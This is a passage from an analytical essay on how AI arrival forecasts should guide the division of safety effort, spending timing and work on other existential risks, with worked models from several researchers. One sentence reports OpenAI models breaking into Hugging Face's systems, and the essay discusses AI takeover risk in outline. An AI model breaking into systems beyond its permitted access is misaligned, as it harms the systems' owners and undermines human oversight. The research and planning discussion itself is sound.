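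Let pᵢ be the probability of timeline i, Lᵢ its leverage and xᵢ the share of effort aimed at it. The planner wants to make this sum as large as possible, with the shares adding up to 1:

V = p₁L₁ log x₁ + p₂L₂ log x₂ + p₃L₃ log x₃

A little more effort on timeline i adds value at the rate pᵢLᵢ/xᵢ. If that rate were higher for one timeline than for another, moving some effort across would raise the total. At the best split the rates are therefore equal, which requires each share to be proportional to pᵢLᵢ:

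xᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃)

The numbers in this example are invented, to illustrate the method.

| When advanced AI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Product | Best share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Later or never | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 22% |

The earliest period is half as likely as the last but receives 50 per cent more effort, because work aimed at it does three times as much good. If returns diminished less sharply, so that the benefit grew with the square root of effort, each period's share would be proportional to the square of the product of its probability and the effectiveness of work aimed at it. The shares would then be 31, 55 and 14 per cent, from the earliest period to the last.

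We can compare this with plans built on one of Kurzweil's dates. Suppose a planner puts 90 per cent of the effort into preparing for 2045 and 5 per cent into each of the earlier periods. We leave some effort in every period because the formula gives an infinite loss for a period with none, which is an artefact, since somebody will always do a little work. The next table shows how much of the budget a planner using the best split could waste and still do as well as a planner who relied on one of these dates.

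| Plan | Split between the three periods | Equivalent to the best split with |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33 / 33 / 33 | 96% of the budget |
| Shares by probability alone | 20 / 40 / 40 | 92% |
| Built on 2029 | 90 / 5 / 5 | 38% |
| Built on 2045 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 27% |

The plan built on 2045 is as bad as losing nearly three-quarters of the money, and the plan built on 2029 is not much better. Ignoring leverage is like losing only 8 per cent, and a planner who knew nothing and split the money equally would lose 4 per cent. With returns like these, putting some money into every period matters far more than getting the shares exactly right.

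The rule describes how a whole field should divide its work. An individual adds only a little to what others are already doing, and so should look for the period that the field has most neglected relative to its proper share. Suppose the field now splits its effort 60, 30 and 10 across the early, middle and late periods. Dividing each period's product by its existing share gives 1.0, 2.7 and 4.0. A newcomer would do the most good by preparing for late arrival, even though that period has the lowest product. Dividing by the existing share already accounts for neglect, so the leverage estimates should not include it as well.

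### Which work to do early

The arithmetic is easy once we have an estimate of the leverage. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord examined one part of that leverage, how the value of an hour of work depends on when someone does it.

People foresee the distant future less clearly than the near future, so a researcher who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later discover that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that the AI industry would have done the work anyway. Later researchers would also know more and have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific technical research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done closer to when the risk arises.

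Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing a movement's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way. Training benefits all the years of work that follow it. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of other people's work, at least until the movement has reached everyone who is easily interested. Some research can't begin until earlier research is finished, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

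He concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on growth, training and strategy, and leave most direct research for later. He allowed for some early research, because a movement with nothing concrete to show would struggle to attract scientists.

The qualitative points have held up well, but the conclusion depended on a date. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for even odds of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and a subgroup's median was later. Ord used these medians to reason that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. He was planning around a median, a habit he criticised twelve years later. If there had been, say, a one-in-six chance of such AI within 20 years, some direct research could not have waited.

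### The case for early scenarios

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up that possibility a year later. He separated a "soon" problem, in which researchers have to make roughly human-level AI safe within 20 years, from a "later" problem, in which such AI arrives in 20 to 70 years. He left out longer timelines because he thought current work would matter less in those cases.

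In his first model, the value of a little extra work on a problem is p × n/r. Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how well people can aim their work at it today, and r is the total work it will have received by the time anyone needs the answer. The division by r comes from the logarithmic returns. Comparing the two problems gives

v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

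He collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at the institute.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| How well people can aim work today, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the time of need, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival, even though late arrival was four or five times as likely, because far less work would get done on early arrival.

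The first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, that work on each problem grows exponentially by attracting more people, so a 1 per cent increase today is still a 1 per cent increase when the answer is due. In that case, only the probabilities and the amount of work already done matter. The value of work on the soon problem relative to the later one is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable.

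Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early scenarios. His caution is justified, because the first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. His more useful finding is that neither kind of work seemed better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project of one kind is often worth more than an ordinary project of the other.

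He also noticed why people might avoid the early scenarios even if the odds justified working on them. Someone who spends twenty years working on a scenario with a 1 per cent chance of happening has a 99 per cent chance of looking foolish afterwards.

His "soon" period ends in 2035, so most of it has passed, and the ratio of ten may have shrunk. Ord now thinks AI risk professionals already strongly favour early scenarios and may even be betting on them, while governments and universities still do far too little about them. On that view, Cotton-Barratt's argument applies much better to a ministry in 2026 than to a safety researcher.

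### When to spend the money

Funders can also save money to spend later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk by the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, and the rest of the money grows.

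Research and influence together make up "preparedness", S. The probability that AGI goes well if it arrives in year t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The constants l and S₀ describe how hard the problem is. Early preparation adds little, then there is a steep stretch where each improvement counts, and finally more preparation hardly helps. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise

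U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d, set at 2 per cent a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. This is again a sum of outcomes weighted by probability, taken over every year instead of three periods.

Tristan Cook supplied the other inputs, under which doubling the research budget makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast, and influence loses half its value in under three years unless the funder renews it. The table gives the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the money remaining each year.

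| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

The movement was spending at most about 3 per cent a year, less than any of these figures. In the medium case with a 2040 median, the best schedule did 15 per cent better than spending a constant 4 per cent.

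The bottom row of the table covers hard problems. If AGI is near, the funder should spend quickly to get as far up the curve as possible. If AGI is distant, the funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part. A funder therefore needs to know both the date and the difficulty to decide whether to hurry.

The model needs about forty inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model also handles research by outsiders poorly and assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. One input, the estimate that the movement had 32.3 billion dollars, soon proved far too high. It included 17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the paper came out. Without his money, the movement's wealth had grown by about 6 per cent a year since 2015, not 21. Cook and Corlouer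 had tested growth of 5 per cent and still found that the funder should spend faster than the movement was spending, though at a lower rate than in their main case. The collapse also illustrates that savings can be lost suddenly, a risk that a smooth growth rate leaves out.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and finds less urgency, with the best spending rate never exceeding 5 per cent a year, even when AGI is expected very soon. Its author says outright that the model isn't correct. In both models, the funder spends faster as the expected date gets closer, but how much faster depends on untested assumptions about returns. A funder can therefore use the models as a reason to spend faster when the expected date moves closer, but not to set the percentage.

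### The 2026 debate about leverage

For years, people who expected AGI soon argued for concentrating on that possibility because few others would have time to help and the danger would be greater. In January 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor questioned this argument in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

One analysis compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies achieves this, progress then accelerates sharply, and governments have done little to prepare. By 2035, China might be ahead, and institutions would have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the transition is probably slower.

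MacAskill and Taylor's main contribution is to point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. The value of such work is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover, and both can vary with the date. They estimated the second factor by multiplying four probabilities:

- that fewer than twenty people don't end up controlling nearly everything
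- that no other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, wrecks civilisation
- that enough of those with power have good enough values
- that people then reason and bargain their way to a good outcome

Taylor's estimates multiply to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill's multiply to 0.044 and 0.068. Her figures are about four to five times his, but they agree that the 2035 future is more valuable, by about 30 per cent on her numbers and 54 per cent on his. An early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence.

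The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the correct figure is 0.16 (her four probabilities are 75, 95, 55 and 40 per cent). On her estimates, the 2035 future is therefore about 75 per cent more valuable than the 2045 one, not 93 per cent. The correction does not change the order of the three dates.

By this calculation, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 should plan for 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came then. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today probably meet that threshold, because skilled people will be scarce on a short timeline. Funders probably don't, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. For work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor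 tentatively favour planning for automation around 2045, because a takeover is less likely to undo that work if automation comes then.

They attach little weight to the numbers and admit that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. The calculation also assumes that nearly all the value of the future comes from outcomes close to the best possible. Someone who thinks an ordinary, flawed but surviving civilisation would have most of that value would put the factor near 1 for every date. The advantage of 2035 would then almost vanish, and the decision would depend on where people can reduce the risk most.

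Ord's case for long timelines rests more on what a person can build in ten years. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he forecasts a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the project keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. Many people's best option is several times better than their second best, so a 20 per cent loss would not change which one they should choose. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He also recalls hesitating to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close.

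Those examples come from someone whose projects succeeded, and many books and organisations achieve nothing. They show that the benefit can be large, but not how often it is. The discount for early arrival is better supported, since it follows from the forecast. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

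Ord adds that the world of 2035 will differ from today's in ways that should change present plans. Other companies may lead the field by then, and the public may support regulation that looks impossible now. People who take that seriously should be less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever currently runs a government or an AI company.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons for planning around short and long timelines, and slightly favours short ones. One of the reasons depends on how dangerous the reader thinks AI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk may lie in unusually early scenarios, when nobody is ready, which favours working on those. If catastrophe is very likely, there may be a real chance of survival only when timelines are long, and work aimed at those scenarios may do more good. Two people with the same forecast but different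 estimates of the danger could therefore reasonably prepare for different decades.

Delaney advises acting as though AGI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast. Delaney acknowledges that in theory we should weigh every timeline rather than plan for a single year, but this shorthand is close to what the rule gives with the illustrative numbers. If the probability for the 2030s is spread evenly, the median arrival date is the middle of 2037. After weighting by leverage, half the effort goes to dates before the autumn of 2033, the 35th percentile of the original forecast.

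#### Switching from short to long

Delaney also argues that moving from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse. A researcher who prepares for 2028 still has time to make a new plan if that forecast proves too early, but one who prepares for 2045 may have no time if that forecast proves too late. Work aimed at early dates can also serve later ones, since the people who test today's systems gain skills and form teams that will still exist in 2035.

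This is a good reason to favour work aimed at early arrival when the choice is otherwise close, but it doesn't apply to work that takes a fixed number of years. Suppose an international inspectorate needs ten years to set up. If governments begin in 2026, it will be ready in 2036. If they wait until 2030 to see whether AGI arrives, it will be ready in 2040. The illustrative forecast gives a 16 per cent chance that AGI arrives between those two dates. Delaney makes the same exception for building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. MacAskill and Taylor also warn that putting off some long-timeline work has drawbacks.

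The asymmetry therefore holds more for people's time than for institutions. A programmer can change projects in a month. For the long timeline, the best projects to start early are those so slow that a field that changed its mind later could not make up the lost time. There may be few enough of these that a field can start most of them now.

Specialisation removes some of the conflict. Delaney thinks staff at AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and secondary-school pupils on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. Hardly anyone then has to cover every timeline for the field to do so.

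### Two decisions

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI a major priority in 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, much as Cotra later did. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, thought its date was nearly impossible to forecast with confidence, but he was comfortable giving "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness" for its arrival within 20 years.

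In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, he argued that the problem was important enough to justify his decision despite a 90 per cent chance that it would not matter in that period. He could think of no other development as likely to be so transformative in a similar time, with such a large gap between the best and worst outcomes. He also regarded 20 years as urgent for a philanthropist, because philanthropy suits improbable, long-term investments and has often taken a very long time to produce results.

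Karnofsky was multiplying probability by leverage before anybody had good evidence about the date. The weak point is the range between his two figures. If transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, work on AI is the better choice only if it would be more than ten times as valuable as the alternative when AI arrives. At 1 per cent, the figure he felt sure of, it would have to be more than a hundred times as valuable. His case therefore depended on a judgement about how valuable the work would be at least as much as on the forecast. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, that alone won't show he was wrong, since he allowed up to a 90 per cent chance that it wouldn't.

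By the time 80,000 Hours turned its proactive effort to AGI in 2025, forecasts had become much shorter. A graph it compiled, which Ord reproduces, shows the average predicted wait for AGI on Metaculus falling from about fifty years to about five within five years. 80,000 Hours based its shift on how soon AGI might arrive, the size of the risks and the shortage of people working on them, which correspond to the terms of the rule.

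The harder question for 80,000 Hours is whom to advise. A student who takes its advice at 20 may need fifteen years to reach a position of influence. MacAskill and Taylor rate outreach to school and college students much lower if automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. An adviser who expects AGI by 2030 should look for mid-career people who can change roles at once, while one whose forecast covers a wide range of dates would keep some effort for students.

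The two organisations also took different amounts of risk. Open Philanthropy added AI to its existing causes and continued to fund the others. An adviser that puts all its proactive effort into one transition depends on others to cover the rest, which is reasonable as long as they do. But organisations read the same forecasts and often the same few writers. If they all concentrate on the next five years, the field will unintentionally leave the rest uncovered.

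### Whether better forecasts would help

Some people who accept all this think forecasters have already told planners most of what planners can use. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, Miles Brundage (2022), who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued that improving the forecasts is important in absolute terms but less useful than it first appears. He thought the most valuable result was persuading people that AGI this century is a serious possibility, and that much of this had been done. He also discussed the technology scholar David Collingridge's dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a technology when it is new and find it hard to change by the time they know more. Collingridge recommended reversible steps, which reduce the need for an accurate date.

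Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thought in 2025 that a plan is probably too fragile if every small change in the forecast alters it. She had seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and find something worse. They were treating the median forecast date as a deadline after which nothing counts, although half the probability lies after that date and the project would have done some good earlier. Her remedy, a pause in developing the most advanced AI, would be worth having on almost any timeline.

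Suppose the true probabilities in the worked example are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 instead of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The best split becomes 45, 40 and 15 per cent, but a planner who keeps the old split loses only as much as if they had wasted 3 per cent of the budget. A forecasting project that cost more than that would not be worth funding just to correct this error.

Large errors do more damage. A planner who sees a 2 per cent chance of AGI before 2030 and a 20 per cent chance in the following decade, when the true figures are 20 and 40, will put almost two-thirds of the effort into the period after that. This is equivalent to losing 43 per cent of the budget. Many officials are probably further off than this. Defenders of forecasting reply to Elmore that careful, evidence-based forecasts have been one of the few things to get such officials' attention. Elmore doubts that forecasts serve this purpose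 well, because they spread panic and invite quarrels over details. Any benefit comes from persuading people who had dismissed the possibility of AGI to take it seriously, which doesn't require a forecast accurate to the year.

Some choices also depend more on dates than how to divide a large budget does. In Cook and Corlouer's hard case, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raises the best spending rate from 8 to 35 per cent. Even a campaign for a pause has to decide whether its volunteers should spend this year lobbying for a bill or recruiting members for a longer fight. A foundation or campaign facing such a choice would benefit from knowing whether AGI is five or fifteen years away, but the difference between five and six years would matter little.

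Leverage may be a better subject for the next study than probability. Doubling a timeline's leverage has the same effect on the allocation as doubling its probability, but Delaney observes that the likelihood of different timelines has received far more attention than where people can do the most good. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues differed by a factor of ten about the relative probability of early and late arrival, and by a factor of more than twenty about how much work each problem would eventually receive. People can at least begin to count that work by asking organisations which years they are preparing for.

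## What the forecasts imply for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

When planners expect advanced AI to arrive affects how much they should spend on other risks, as well as how they divide the AI budget. Suppose advanced AI will either end the danger from pandemics and nuclear war or change it so much that today's precautions become useless. Work on those risks would then protect people only until AI arrives, so the earlier it arrives, the less harm that work can prevent.

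### Counting the danger before AI arrives

Suppose everything except AI has a constant 0.1 per cent chance of causing human extinction each year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999, so the chance of extinction within T years is

1 − 0.999ᵀ

The existential risk from dangers other than AI is about 0.5 per cent over 5 years, 2 per cent over 20 and 7 per cent over 75. A planner who expects the Singularity in 5 years therefore has about a fourteenth as much of this risk to prevent beforehand as one who expects it in 75. The reasoning doesn't depend on AI being beneficial, because human extinction caused by AI would also end the risk from pandemics.

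The yearly rate of 0.1 per cent comes from the economist Nicholas Stern, who used it in his 2006 review of climate change. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, the risk over 75 years would be about 0.7 per cent.

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, collected in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), are closer to Stern's. They cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, and the estimates for risks other than AI combine to about 8.7 per cent a century. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the hundred years.

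| Risk | Ord's estimate for a century | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.17% | 0.68% | 2.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.075% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.075% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005% | 0.002% | 0.0075% |
| Everything except AI | About 1 in 11 | 0.45% | 1.8% | 6.6% |

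If Ord's estimates are roughly right, engineered pandemics pose a greater existential risk over 5 years than nuclear war does over 75. Choosing which of the two to prioritise therefore depends much more on those estimates, which are judgements, than on when AI arrives.

Spreading the risk evenly over time is least realistic for climate change. Warming might cause extinction if temperatures rose by 10 to 20°C, which could not happen within a decade or two. If AI arrives by 2040 and can deal with the problem, the existential danger from climate change before then is close to zero. But most people who work on climate change want to prevent floods, droughts and crop failures that would harm people long before warming threatened extinction. An AI forecast weakens their case only if they expect AI to prevent those harms too.

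The calculation also needs a whole forecast rather than a single date. The invented forecast used earlier to divide effort among timelines gives a 20 per cent chance of advanced AI before 2030, 40 per cent in the 2030s and 40 per cent later or never. Its median is 2037, about eleven years away, which implies a risk of 1.1 per cent at Stern's rate. Using waits of 2, 9 and 75 years for the three periods, weighted by their probabilities, gives 3.3 per cent. The median understates the risk by a factor of three because most of the risk comes from the long timelines.

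Slow projects lose more of their value than quick ones if AI arrives early. A network of laboratories that takes four years to build would protect people for only one year if AI arrived in five years, and for 71 years if it arrived in 75. A measure that works immediately prevents the same amount of harm this year whatever the forecast.

The weakest assumption is that other risks can be ignored once AI arrives. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, but that would not reduce the number of nuclear warheads. The calculation should run until AI can remove the other dangers, which may be much later. At Stern's rate, the total risk is 0.3 per cent by 2029 and 1.9 per cent by 2045. AI might also remove only part of the danger. If it arrived in 5 years and halved the yearly risk from then on, the total over 75 years would be 3.9 per cent, more than half the total without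 AI.

### The time of perils

Some people who work on existential risk expect AI to permanently make the world much safer. Their view is a version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* defines as the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who popularised the phrase, thought technology had given people the power to destroy themselves before they had the wisdom to control it.

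A singularity would provide a way out of this period. A superintelligence that shared human aims might keep detecting dangerous pathogens and preventing wars indefinitely. McAleese argues that such a machine would, by definition, be safe itself and powerful enough to eliminate the other dangers. But defining it this way doesn't establish that anybody will build one, or that any intelligence could prevent every catastrophe.

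The expected fall in risk matters because of a result in David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023). He begins with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk stays at 20 per cent a century, the expected value of the future equals that of four centuries like this one, compared with 999 centuries if the risk stays at 0.1 per cent.

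In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but if it stays high, humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and the two effects cancel. People who think the danger is very high therefore can't use the danger alone to show that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

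The result changes if the danger is temporary. Let the high risk last N centuries and then fall to a lower level for good, and let V be the value of the future from that point. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V

The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing a 20 per cent risk by a tenth. Thorstad's own table starts at two centuries of danger, so the one-century column here comes from his formula.

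| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 both belong in the first column, as does 2090, so the model's result is the same whichever date is right. Ending the danger a century sooner raises the value by a quarter, from 16 to 20, whereas making the later world ten times safer raises it tenfold. A singularity therefore supports the case for reducing existential risk mainly by making people safe afterwards, and that safety has to last. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, humanity would survive about a thousand centuries on average.

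Thorstad examines three other reasons to expect lasting safety and finds none of them strong enough. The first is that humanity may become wiser, but he sees only modest trends in that direction. He calculates that even if all countries acted as one, the largest would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as it has acting alone. The second is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption is worth less to them. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger and that safety research can add to it, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. The third is that people may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 a century, and settlement would probably not protect them from a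 hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, because answering it would raise too many questions for one paper. His challenge is strong against people who expect gradual progress to bring safety, but it doesn't refute the view that a superintelligence will bring it. He has to answer that view with his separate objections to the singularity hypothesis.

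Readers of his 2022 forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questioned whether the hypothesis needs such strong support. One argued that humanity's long history shows the risk used to be low, so anyone who accepts that it is high now must expect it either to stay high or to fall again, and neither is obviously stranger. Another replied that several simple patterns, such as a steady trend or rare sudden jumps, favour continued high risk. The first reader partly agreed, and thought such considerations might justify giving the time of perils a probability between 0.1 and 10 per cent, but not one in 100,000.

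Even a small chance that the danger is temporary could make reducing this century's risk much more valuable. Suppose we give a 10 per cent chance to a time of perils that lasts one century and is followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, and otherwise expect constant danger. Reducing this century's risk is then worth about 21 times as much as it would be if we were certain of constant danger. With a 1 per cent chance it is worth three times as much, and with a 0.1 per cent chance only 1.2 times. Thorstad therefore needs to do more than show that the time of perils hypothesis is unproven. But these probabilities make anything from an enormous difference to hardly any, and nobody has a good way to choose among them.

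If AI will make humanity safe for a very long time, then dying out just before it arrives would be an immense loss, whether the cause was a virus or a badly designed machine. Preventing a percentage point of pandemic risk is therefore worth as much as preventing a percentage point of AI risk, although an early arrival date leaves less pandemic risk to prevent.

### Whether a later arrival would be safer

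McAleese uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks to consider whether we should want superintelligence sooner or later. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't build up while we wait. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make that step safe but leaves people exposed to state risks for longer.

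McAleese compares the two effects with these inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 | 50% | His guess, between Ord's 10% after a great deal of safety work and 90% or more after none |
| Fall in that chance for each year of alignment research | 1 percentage point | His guess, equivalent to solving the problem in 50 years |
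| State risk, such as nuclear war and climate change | 0.003% a year | Ord's estimates |
| Step risks from other technologies, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions | About 8% a century | Ord's estimates |

On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year reduces AI risk by about 300 times as much as it increases state risk. McAleese concludes that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could wait a thousand years for superintelligence without adding much risk.

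The risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delaying superintelligence. If superintelligence came first, it might protect humanity from engineered pandemics and dangerous nanotechnology, so people would face one major risk instead of several. McAleese considers this a real argument for speed but notes that hurrying would leave less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. He would rather slow down the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

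McAleese does not convert the 8 per cent risk from engineered pandemics into a yearly figure. Spread evenly over the century, it is about 0.09 per cent a year, so a year's delay would still remove about eleven times as much risk as it added, a much smaller ratio than 300. He says estimates within a factor of ten of the truth are good enough for his purpose. That is correct for nuclear war and climate change, but only just correct for engineered pandemics, because if alignment research reduced AI risk by 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 1, delay would bring almost no net benefit.

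McAleese guesses that AI risk would fall at a roughly steady rate, but he allows that alignment research could have diminishing returns. If AI risk started at 50 per cent and halved every twenty years, the yearly gain from waiting would fall below 0.09 percentage points after about 85 years, and further delay would do more harm than good.

The same figures show how much a forecast could change our estimate of the total danger. On his assumptions, the AI risk is 42 per cent if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 27 per cent if it arrives in 2045. The other risks add less than 1.5 percentage points to the total for the later date, so nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from the two inputs he guessed.

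A delay may also fail to produce the year of useful research that McAleese assumes. He warns that if computer hardware keeps getting cheaper during the delay, more organisations will be able to build a superintelligence, and some may have no safety team. Whether a later date is safer depends on what causes the delay. A treaty that slowed both chips and software would avoid this problem, but a delay caused by a shortage of good ideas might not if chips kept improving.

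### Where the risks interact

The discussion so far has treated the yearly risk from everything else as constant until AI arrives. That assumption is unlikely to hold for biology and computer security, because AI can make both more dangerous long before it surpasses people at everything. A system that helped an ordinary laboratory worker through the difficult steps of making a pathogen would raise the danger even if it could do nothing else well. Researchers have already used AI to design viruses from scratch, as Jack Clark mentioned in his 2026 lecture, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

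Suppose we change the first calculation so that AI arrives in five years and the annual risk from everything else stays at 0.1 per cent for two years, then rises to 0.5 per cent for the next three because of what earlier AI systems can do. The total risk is then 1.7 per cent instead of 0.5, as much as 17 years at the old rate. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an early AI date can be a reason to do more about pandemics.

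The extra urgency applies mainly to measures that could take effect within a couple of years. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check requests against lists of dangerous sequences, health services can stockpile protective masks, and hospitals can fix known weaknesses in their computers.

Other risks can also make AI more dangerous. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that a nuclear war would probably not kill everybody, which is one reason Ord's estimate for it is so low. But McAleese argues that war, or even bad relations between the great powers, could wreck cooperation on AI and encourage governments to race. Suppose such a war had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would raise the risk from AI by five percentage points. The chance of war would then add 0.05 points a year to the risk from AI, fifty times Ord's figure for nuclear war itself. Diplomacy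 that prevents war may therefore do more to reduce AI risk than the direct estimate suggests, especially if AI is coming soon.

Climate change could strain international relations in a similar way, but more slowly, so this argument is stronger if AI timelines are long. McAleese adds that reducing other risks would make it safer to delay AI if alignment turned out to need more time. Pandemic preparedness is therefore valuable partly because it would make such a delay safer.

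### The charge of distraction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that talk of a singularity was harmful. In a 2015 essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, he accepted that it was possible in principle but argued that the alarm distracted people from a more pressing problem, one that did not depend on Moore's law or any new breakthrough. He feared that we would hand over decisions to machines that don't understand what they are doing, and lose the skills to manage without them.

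Other critics say that worry about an AI catastrophe draws attention away from other problems. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people overestimate the danger of a machine that wipes out humanity and greatly underestimate the dangers of lost privacy, faked videos and algorithms that score citizens. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead of fearmongering. It also cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics complained of an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

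These writers claim that existential risk from AI is small or speculative, and that discussing it reduces attention to other things. The two claims need different evidence because either could be true without the other. For example, even if the risk is large, discussing it could still draw too much attention away from other things.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the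 *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If stories about extinction distract people from present harms, those who read them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

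| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 5-point scale | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 5-point scale | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
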